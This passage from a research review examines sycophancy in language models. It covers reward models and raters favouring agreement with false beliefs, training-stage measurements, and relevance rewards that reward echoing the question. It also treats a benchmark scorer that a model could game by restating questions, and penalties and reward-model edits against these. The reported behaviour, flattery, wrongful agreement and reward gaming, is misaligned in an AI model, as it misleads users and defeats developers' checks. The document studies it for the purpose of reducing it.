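Closeness to the prompt is an unlikely cause, because both replies in the researchers' example repeat the question about equally. The agreeing reply says that muscle "can turn into fat", and the correcting reply says that it "cannot turn into fat". Style is a more plausible cause. To get agreeing replies, the researchers instructed the model to justify the user's answer and never admit that it might be wrong, which could make those replies sound more confident. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and they did not control for length. Their prompts also included "What is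 your favorite color?" with the user guessing blue, which involves no false belief. The 30–40% figure is therefore a rough estimate of how often reward models favour false agreement.

The researchers next applied best-of-N sampling to replies from a different model. With a larger N, the selected replies agreed more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher and less often on prompts where correction had scored higher. This is partly built into the test, because the same reward model produced the original scores and was used to select the replies, but it shows that the difference in scores carried over to another model's replies. A public model trained with reinforcement learning also agreed with false beliefs more often than the same model before that training.

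A majority of raters can prefer agreement without creating such a gap. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in average reward equals the average log-odds that an agreeing reply beats a correcting one. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat corrections 60% of the time, while the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters would choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds would be

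$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx -0.09$$

so corrections would get the higher average reward. Counting how often agreement wins can therefore give the wrong prediction for what training will do.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the asker's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate replies to their own prompts, since they then share any misconception in the prompt, but they did not test this. Sharma and colleagues' human raters had not written the prompts and tended to prefer corrections that came with an explanation, but the study had no comparison group of raters who had written the prompts. A fair test would have both the writer of a prompt and a stranger rate the same replies.

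In the best-known public failure, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI blamed giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. This is a company's explanation of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment. If the signals came from users rating replies to their own messages, the episode would fit the conjecture about self-rating.

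### Three models, stage by stage

If people's preferences are the main source of agreement, models should agree with the asker much more after training on those preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* tests this with three models whose developers published versions from each stage of training. The models first learn to predict text (pretraining), then learn to imitate example answers, and then learn from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Two, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, finish with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

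The researchers gave every version three tests:

- **Pushback.** The model answers a maths or medical question correctly and the user objects, sometimes with an invented citation. The score is how often the model switches to a wrong answer.
- **Opinion.** The user describes their background and views, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is how often it sides with the user, and 50% is neutral.
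- **Social.** This combines four of ELEPHANT's measures, three of which concern validation and indirectness and one of which concerns framing.

| Test | Model | Pretraining | Imitation | Preferences | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushback | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Pushback | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Pushback | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
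| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised four of the nine scores, lowered four and left one unchanged, with an average change of only about 0.3 percentage points. Between pretraining and the end of imitation training, the opinion scores rose by 8 to 20 points and the social scores by 27 to 35. OLMo's opinion score rose another 11.7 points in its last stage, which used checkable answers. Neither a preference for agreement nor a reward for relevance obviously explains that rise.

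Some of the early scores are hard to interpret. In the pushback test, when the user objected to a pretrained model's first answer, the prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", a cue to change the answer. In the opinion test, a model that has only learned to predict text may side with the user because it is predicting what that person would say next. The comparison between imitation and preference training is more reliable, because by then all three models were answering as chatbots.

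The paper reports that models were at least 92% as sycophantic after imitation as after preference training. For the opinion test, this ratio understates the effect of preference training because a neutral model would score 50%. Tülu scored 34.8 points above neutral after imitation and 42.0 points above it after preference training, so measured from neutral, it was 83% as sycophantic after imitation.

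The researchers also looked for the source of this agreement in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that separated agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from the imitation stage, which also had 7 to 43 times as many training examples as the preference stage, counting repeats.

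Strengthening this pattern made SmolLM3 and Tülu much more sycophantic, so it has some connection with sycophancy, but it probably captures other things too. A typical example from Tülu's highest-scoring dataset is a question about how much a Mr. Johnson will spend on pool tickets and snacks for his children, which contains no opinion to agree with. The researchers note that high-scoring datasets often feature named people and cheerful words, and that the scores do not prove that a dataset caused sycophancy.

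### How each side can answer the other

Preferences could still be responsible for the pattern, because leading chatbots that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the imitation data. The researchers accept that they could not trace this influence. They scored a separate dataset of human preferences, which produced the pattern less strongly than either stage's data, but that result is weak evidence about text written by chatbots.

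In the preference data for all three families, preferred replies also produced the pattern more strongly on average than rejected ones. Models that already agree most of the time have little room to agree more. In the reweighting formula, the factor p(1−p), where p is how often the model agrees, falls from 0.25 at 50% agreement to about 0.07 at 92%.

Sycophancy may come from earlier stages of training. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and thought that pretraining and imitation had probably contributed. Shapira and colleagues' formula predicts how a reward changes the rate of agreement, but not how high that rate is to begin with. Both explanations could be partly right, since a model could learn to agree through imitation and then agree more or less often depending on the reward.

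### Which kinds of agreement people and judges reward

Agreement is often correct, and counting it as sycophancy can make people's preferences look worse than they are. To account for this, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to assess both whether the user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it, in three collections of human choices. The gap in the table is how often people preferred the reply that agreed more, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less.

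| Data | Overall gap | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

People's preference for agreement was modest and often strongest where the user was right. Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, was an exception for moral and interpersonal claims. Cheng and colleagues' mixed results on replies that accept the user's framing also suggest that the effect depends on the data. Still, a model trained mostly on valid claims could learn that agreement is rewarded and then agree with invalid ones.

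The researchers also tested whether automated judges teach agreement. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. Claude Opus then wrote grading instructions for each value from a prompt that didn't mention sycophancy. Some of these instructions openly rewarded agreement. For example, those for social harmony favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

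The researchers trained copies of a small Llama model with GRPO, using judges that rewarded either a value or its opposite. After 1,000 steps, every copy trained to show a value wrongly agreed more often than the copy trained against it. The average rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, compared with 37.9% under a neutral judge. The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. Among twenty values chosen at random, some increased wrong agreement and others reduced it, so whether a judge rewards agreement depends on its instructions.

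Responsiveness, one of the 20 chosen values, is close to relevance. Rewarding responsiveness instead of its opposite raised wrongful agreement by 3.7 points, one of the five largest effects. But the researchers describe the five instructions with the largest effects as the ones that most directly reward qualities like validation and deference, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding relevance.

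### Recent models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also used messages designed to draw out unjustified agreement to test 14 released models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, all of which now have successors. Rates of wrongful agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so a model can complete modern training and still rarely agree when it shouldn't.

How often models agree with the asker depends largely on the test. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which a statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to accept wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families.

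Information about the user can also increase wrongful agreement. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a paragraph describing the user, placed just before the message, raised it by 7.0 points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A paragraph describing someone else made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

Models also agreed wrongly in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when the user seemed open to it. A model that had learned to please people might behave this way, but it is not obvious why a model that had only learned to stay close to the prompt would. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of messages may have differed in other ways.

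### How much a relevance reward could explain

A relevance reward is probably a minor cause of agreement with openly stated views. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, the models already sided with the user on 80–92% of opinion questions after imitation training, which uses no reward. Relevance scores could have contributed indirectly if developers used them to filter the example answers or to train the chatbots that wrote them, but the paper offers no evidence of this.

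The effect in the responsiveness experiment was 3.7 points, much smaller than the 8 to 20 points that opinion scores rose by the end of imitation training. The comparison is rough because the models and tests were different. Longer training might have increased the 3.7-point effect, but a judge that rewarded relevance without deference would probably have reduced it.

A relevance reward could contribute more to agreement if the judge's instructions treated the user's opinion as part of what a reply must address. The instructions for one of the 20 values, user-centricity, favoured replies that "treat the user as the authority on their own situation". A relevance judge with a similar instruction might mark down disagreement as a failure to engage with the user. The reward could also contribute more when someone implies a view through a "why" question instead of stating it.

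## Rewarding relevance without paying for repetition

A relevance score should measure what a reply adds that bears on the question, beyond what the question already says. If a question leaves N equally likely answers open and a reply leaves n of them, a simple measure of this *added relevance*, in bits, is

$$\text{added relevance} = \log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

Suppose someone knows only that the capital of France is one of ten cities. Repeating the question leaves all ten open and adds 0 bits. "It isn't Lyon" adds 0.15 bits. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" each add 3.3 bits, so restating the question in the answer doesn't change the score.

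The list of possible answers to "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" has to include "he didn't", or a reply that corrects the question won't match anything on the list. The false answer (Reply B) still gets a high score because the measure doesn't test whether answers are true. A developer would need a separate check for accuracy.

Real questions rarely come with a list of possible answers, so a scorer has to estimate added relevance. Subtracting the copy baseline from every reply's score would not change what the model learns, because the baseline is the same for every reply to a question. It disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, and it also cancels out of the reweighting formula, so a useful correction has to depend on the reply.

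### Restatement worth keeping

Some restatement adds useful information. If someone asks what time it is in Georgia, the answer "In Georgia, the country, it's 9 p.m." repeats part of the question but also makes clear which Georgia it refers to. An asker who meant the US state can see that the answer doesn't apply.

Repetition can also help a model find the answer. Each token in a prompt can draw only on earlier ones, so when a list comes before the question about it, the question can't affect how the model processes the list. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) gave seven models each prompt twice in a row, so that the second copy could draw on all of the first. When the models answered without reasoning first, the doubled prompt did better in 47 of 70 comparisons and worse in none, counting only differences that passed a fairly lenient statistical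 test. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy at giving the 25th name in a list of 50 rose from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help.

*Asking Again and Again* (2024) found that repetition made no difference, but Leviathan and colleagues say that study repeated only the question, not the whole prompt. They also found that repetition helped little when models reasoned step by step (5 results better, 1 worse and 22 unchanged), and suggest this is because such reasoning often starts by repeating the request.

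A model can get this benefit from a repeated prompt or from its own reasoning, so the user doesn't have to read the repetition. A developer could therefore penalise echo in the final answer but not in the reasoning. If a model answers without reasoning first, removing an opening restatement might reduce accuracy, so the developer should check accuracy as well as style.

### Testing a score

Researchers can begin by scoring bare copies of a few hundred questions, along with good answers and off-topic replies. The copies should score about as low as the off-topic replies, but on Krishna and colleagues' validation questions, copies scored within about a point of the longest human answer.

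A score can pass this test and still favour needless restatement in real answers. The next test is to score pairs of replies that differ only in restatement, such as "Paris" and "You asked about the capital of France. It's Paris." A third version with an unrelated sentence of the same length would show whether any gain comes from length alone. Even a small gain matters, because if restating adds 0.05 to the score, training at a pressure of 10 raises the relative odds of the restating reply by about 65%. Researchers should also check whether the model's own replies tend to score higher when they restate the question, even if the restatement isn't what raises the score.

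The third test concerns false premises. It needs four kinds of reply to each question, so that researchers can separate the effect of accepting the premise from the effect of wording:

| | Reuses the question's words | Uses other words |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the premise | "Einstein failed mathematics at school because the lessons bored him." (B) | "The lessons bored him." |
| Corrects the premise | "Einstein did not fail mathematics at school; he excelled at it." (C) | "That story is a myth; his marks were excellent." (D) |

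Comparing rows shows whether the score favours replies that accept false premises, and comparing columns shows whether it favours repetition. Shapira and colleagues' comparison of agreeing and correcting replies is a good model for the row comparison, with added controls for wording and length. The test should also include questions with true premises, to catch scores that reward needless objections.

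The last test requires training two copies of a model that differ only in whether the reward includes the relevance score. Researchers would then measure restatement, echo, mirroring, premise acceptance and agreement in both copies and in the base policy. Okulska and colleagues' test for word-for-word echoes is easy to automate, but detecting paraphrases requires a human or a language model judge. To be 95% confident that a model echoes less than 0.1% of the time, researchers would need about 3,000 replies without a single echo.

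### A restated question counted as an answer

These tests should cover the whole scoring process, including any program that extracts the answer from a reply. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026) audited FLARE, a set of financial tests for language models, in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure*. Many of FLARE's questions name the possible answers, for example by asking whether a share price "will rise or fall". One of its scoring rules goes through a fixed list of answers and takes the first one that appears anywhere in the reply as the model's answer.

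One model began its reply, "To determine whether the closing price of GILD will rise or fall". This only restates the question, but the program recorded it as a prediction that the price would rise, because "rise" comes first on the list.

The researchers found 4,077 replies from six small open models in which the program had recorded an answer from the model's restatement of the question. With the restatements removed, 1,055 replies (26%) contained no answer, though some might have reached one without the 128-token limit. Another 2,168 gave a different answer from the one recorded. Grading the model's own answer would have changed 1,365 of those from wrong to right and 515 from right to wrong.

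The audit involved no training, but its results suggest how such a program would work as a reward. On a test about credit risk, the first answer on the list was "good", which was correct 66% of the time. Two models that restated nearly every question scored 66%. Hermes 3, which answered every question without restating any, scored about 35%. A model like Hermes could raise its reward by learning to restate the question and then stop. On a test of sentiment in financial news, restated questions scored 19%, so restating would usually lower the reward. The effect of restating depends partly on the order of a list that the model never sees.

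### Subtracting the overlap

Research on paraphrasing has a similar problem. Copying a sentence preserves its meaning perfectly but is useless as a paraphrase. Sun and Zhou (2012), in *Joint Learning of a Dual SMT System for Paraphrase Generation*, proposed a score called iBLEU, which subtracts a paraphrase's overlap with the original sentence from its overlap with human-written references:

$$\text{iBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU}(c, \text{references}) - (1-\alpha)\,\text{BLEU}(c, s)$$

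Here c is the paraphrase, s is the original sentence, and α is between 0 and 1. A lower α means a larger penalty for copying. Sun and Zhou paraphrased English sentences by machine-translating them into Chinese and back, and tuned the translation systems to raise iBLEU. Two people then rated 100 of the results, giving 200 ratings for each value of α.

| α | Overlap with references | Overlap with original | Ratings of "same meaning" |
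|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no penalty) | 30.8 | 53.5 | 114 |
| 0.9 | 28.3 | 48.1 | 92 |
| 0.8 | 27.4 | 35.6 | 91 |
| 0.7 | 23.3 | 26.3 | 60 |

The penalty halved copying but also made the paraphrases less faithful. Most of the ratings that dropped fell to "almost same meaning", but when α was below 0.6, the sentences became incomprehensible.

Later researchers kept the idea. *Factorising Meaning and Form for Intent-Preserving Paraphrasing* (2021) used iBLEU because systems that mostly copied their input got fairly high BLEU scores. *SMCLM* (2025) used versions that reward similar embeddings and penalise similar wording.

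Answering questions is different because a good answer may need the question's words. The table shows the same kind of subtraction for the two invented judges from the discussion of false premises. One rewards direct answers, and the other rewards telling the asker what they need to know. The corrected score is 0.8 times the judge's score minus 0.2 times the share of the question's words that the reply repeats.

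| Reply | Direct-answer judge | Corrected | Asker's-needs judge | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | 0.0 | −0.20 | 0.0 | −0.20 |
| B (false answer) | 1.0 | 0.66 | 0.1 | −0.06 |
| C (correction in the question's words) | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| D (correction in other words) | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.9 | 0.72 |

The copy's score drops below zero, as intended. But the subtraction also puts D ahead of C by 0.17, though the second judge rated them equally. At a pressure of 10, training would multiply the ratio of D's probability to C's by more than five. C is a clear and accurate correction, and it loses points only for mentioning the claim it denies.

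### Masking the question's words

Another option is to delete the question's words from each reply before scoring it. A reply that only copies the question is then empty, and "The capital of France is Paris" becomes "Paris", so restating the question doesn't raise the score.

Masking can also destroy a reply's meaning. Reply C becomes "not he excelled it", while Reply B becomes "because the lessons bored him", which is still a readable reason. A judge that saw only the masked text might well prefer Reply B, even though it is false. Removing only the passages that restate the question, as Cao and colleagues did in their audit, is safer but requires a reliable way to find them.

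*Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation* (2020) describes a gentler method that works while the model is writing. It lowers the probability of any word that would continue a sequence from the input, and the penalty grows with the length of the sequence, up to four words. With the simplest settings, the penalty is 1 for a single shared word and 10 (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) for the fourth word of a copied sequence. The model could then mention Einstein with only a small penalty but would be much less likely to repeat the whole question. Reply C would still incur the full penalty for "fail mathematics at school".

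### A penalty for echo

A developer who can detect echoes can penalise them directly. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from making a behaviour more common:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

β is the optimisation pressure, and m₁ and m₀ are the average weights of replies with and without the behaviour, as in the reweighting formula. The trainer subtracts λ from the reward of every reply that shows the behaviour. Among all policies that show it no more often than the base policy, the result is the one closest to what training would have produced without the penalty. The theorem is about agreement with false beliefs, but the same argument works for any yes-or-no behaviour, including echo.

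In the earlier example, echoes scored 0.9, other replies scored 0.6 and the pressure was 10. The average weights were e⁹ and e⁶, so

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{10}\ln\frac{e^9}{e^6} = \frac{3}{10} = 0.3$$

Echoes then score 0.6 like every other answer, so training leaves their share unchanged. If the model echoed 10% of the time before training, it still does so afterwards, instead of 69% of the time.

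The right penalty is less obvious when scores vary. If 1% of the other replies in the example are excellent and score 1.0, the formula gives a penalty of about 0.26 at a pressure of 10. At a pressure of 60, it gives zero because the excellent replies already displace the echoes.

The main practical difficulty is detecting echoes. Suppose a detector misses one echo in five, perhaps because those echoes are paraphrases. If the base rate of echoes is 10%, the missed ones make up 2% of replies and keep their reward of 0.9. At a pressure of 10, they grow to 29% of replies, and the total share of echoes rises to about 35%. The model has mostly learned to echo in ways that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit a detector's errors in this way. But a detector that is too sensitive penalises useful restatement.

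Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt also takes too much computation for large-scale training, so they suggest a single penalty that works on average. For example, a penalty of 0.3 would be too small for a question where echoes have an advantage of 0.5, and too large for one where the advantage is 0.1. They did not test their penalty in training, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

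### Changing the scorer

Developers can train the scorer to rank echoes low instead of correcting its scores afterwards. Replika included the user's own message among the wrong replies in its training examples, which largely stopped its system from ranking echoes near the top. But if every reply that reuses the question's words is a bad example, the scorer may learn to mark down Reply C as well, so the good examples should include useful restatement.

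In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compared similar retraining with a method that needs fewer resources. For the retraining, they supplemented a reward model's ordinary training data with pairs of replies that differed in features such as length, confidence or flattery. Across five reward models, this raised average accuracy on three tests of superficial bias by 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 percentage points, though one model's accuracy fell on two of the tests.

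The cheaper method changes only the last step of the reward model, which multiplies a list of numbers h representing the reply by a list of weights w and adds up the results. The researchers found the direction C in which h tends to move as a feature such as length increases, then removed some or all of that direction from the weights:

$$w' = w - k\,\frac{w \cdot C}{C \cdot C}\,C$$

Here k is the strength of the edit. If w is (2, 1) and C is (1, 0), a full edit (k = 1) leaves (0, 1), so movement along C no longer affects the reward. But good replies may also tend to lie in that direction, so the researchers only allowed edits that reduced accuracy on ordinary preference data by at most two percentage points. Combining several edits raised accuracy on the three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points.

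They then trained two small chatbots with GRPO, using one of the reward models before and after editing. Claude Sonnet 5 assessed replies to 100 new prompts. It was told to count as unnecessary verbosity any restating of the question, filler or other material that adds no information.

| Chatbot | Reward model used | Quality (1–10) | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% |
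| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% |

Both chatbots were less verbose with the edited reward model than with the original, and their quality was not clearly worse. The sycophancy results are less certain because each percentage point represents a single reply. Liu and colleagues did not report restatement separately, so the drop in verbosity could have come entirely from shorter explanations or less filler.

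### Why changing the wording can't fix a false premise

All the corrections for echo act on a reply's wording, but a reply can accept a false premise in any words. In the table of corrected scores, Reply B still beats Reply D under the direct-answer judge, by 0.66 to 0.24. Setting α below about 0.5 would put D ahead of B. But "The lessons bored him" makes the same mistake as B without using any of the question's words, so it incurs no penalty. If the judge gives it 1.0, as it does B, its corrected score is α, while D's is 0.3α, so it scores higher than D for every α above zero. A heavier penalty would only teach the model to express the mistake in different words.

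Masking has the same weakness, because the false reason remains after masking. Shapira and colleagues' penalty could work here if it applied to accepting premises instead of echoing, but like the asker's-needs judge, it would depend on knowing which premises are false.

### What developers' guidelines ask for

AI companies publish guidelines for how their models should behave, and these can influence both training and evaluation. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's intentions for its model Claude and say the document plays a crucial role in training. In online notes, wphillipmoore (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting Claude to be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic" and to avoid sycophancy. The notes also describe deliberately vague answers meant to placate people as a breach of honesty.

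The February 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything and "may politely push back" when a request goes against the user's interests (quoted in separate notes by wphillipmoore, 2026). These passages concern flattery and deference, so a model could follow all of them and still open every answer by repeating the user's question.

A written rule may also have little effect if the reward favours the behaviour it discourages. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew. According to OpenAI, as quoted in *SpecEval* (2025), the changes that made the model more sycophantic included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those users were rating replies to their own messages, so the episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about self-rating.

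Guidelines are more useful when developers measure whether models follow them. Willison (2026) quotes an Anthropic study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, spoke frankly and gave praise in proportion to the merit of people's ideas. It found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A developer could run a similar classifier before and after adding a relevance reward, and should look at each subject separately, because a low overall rate can hide a much higher rate in some subjects.
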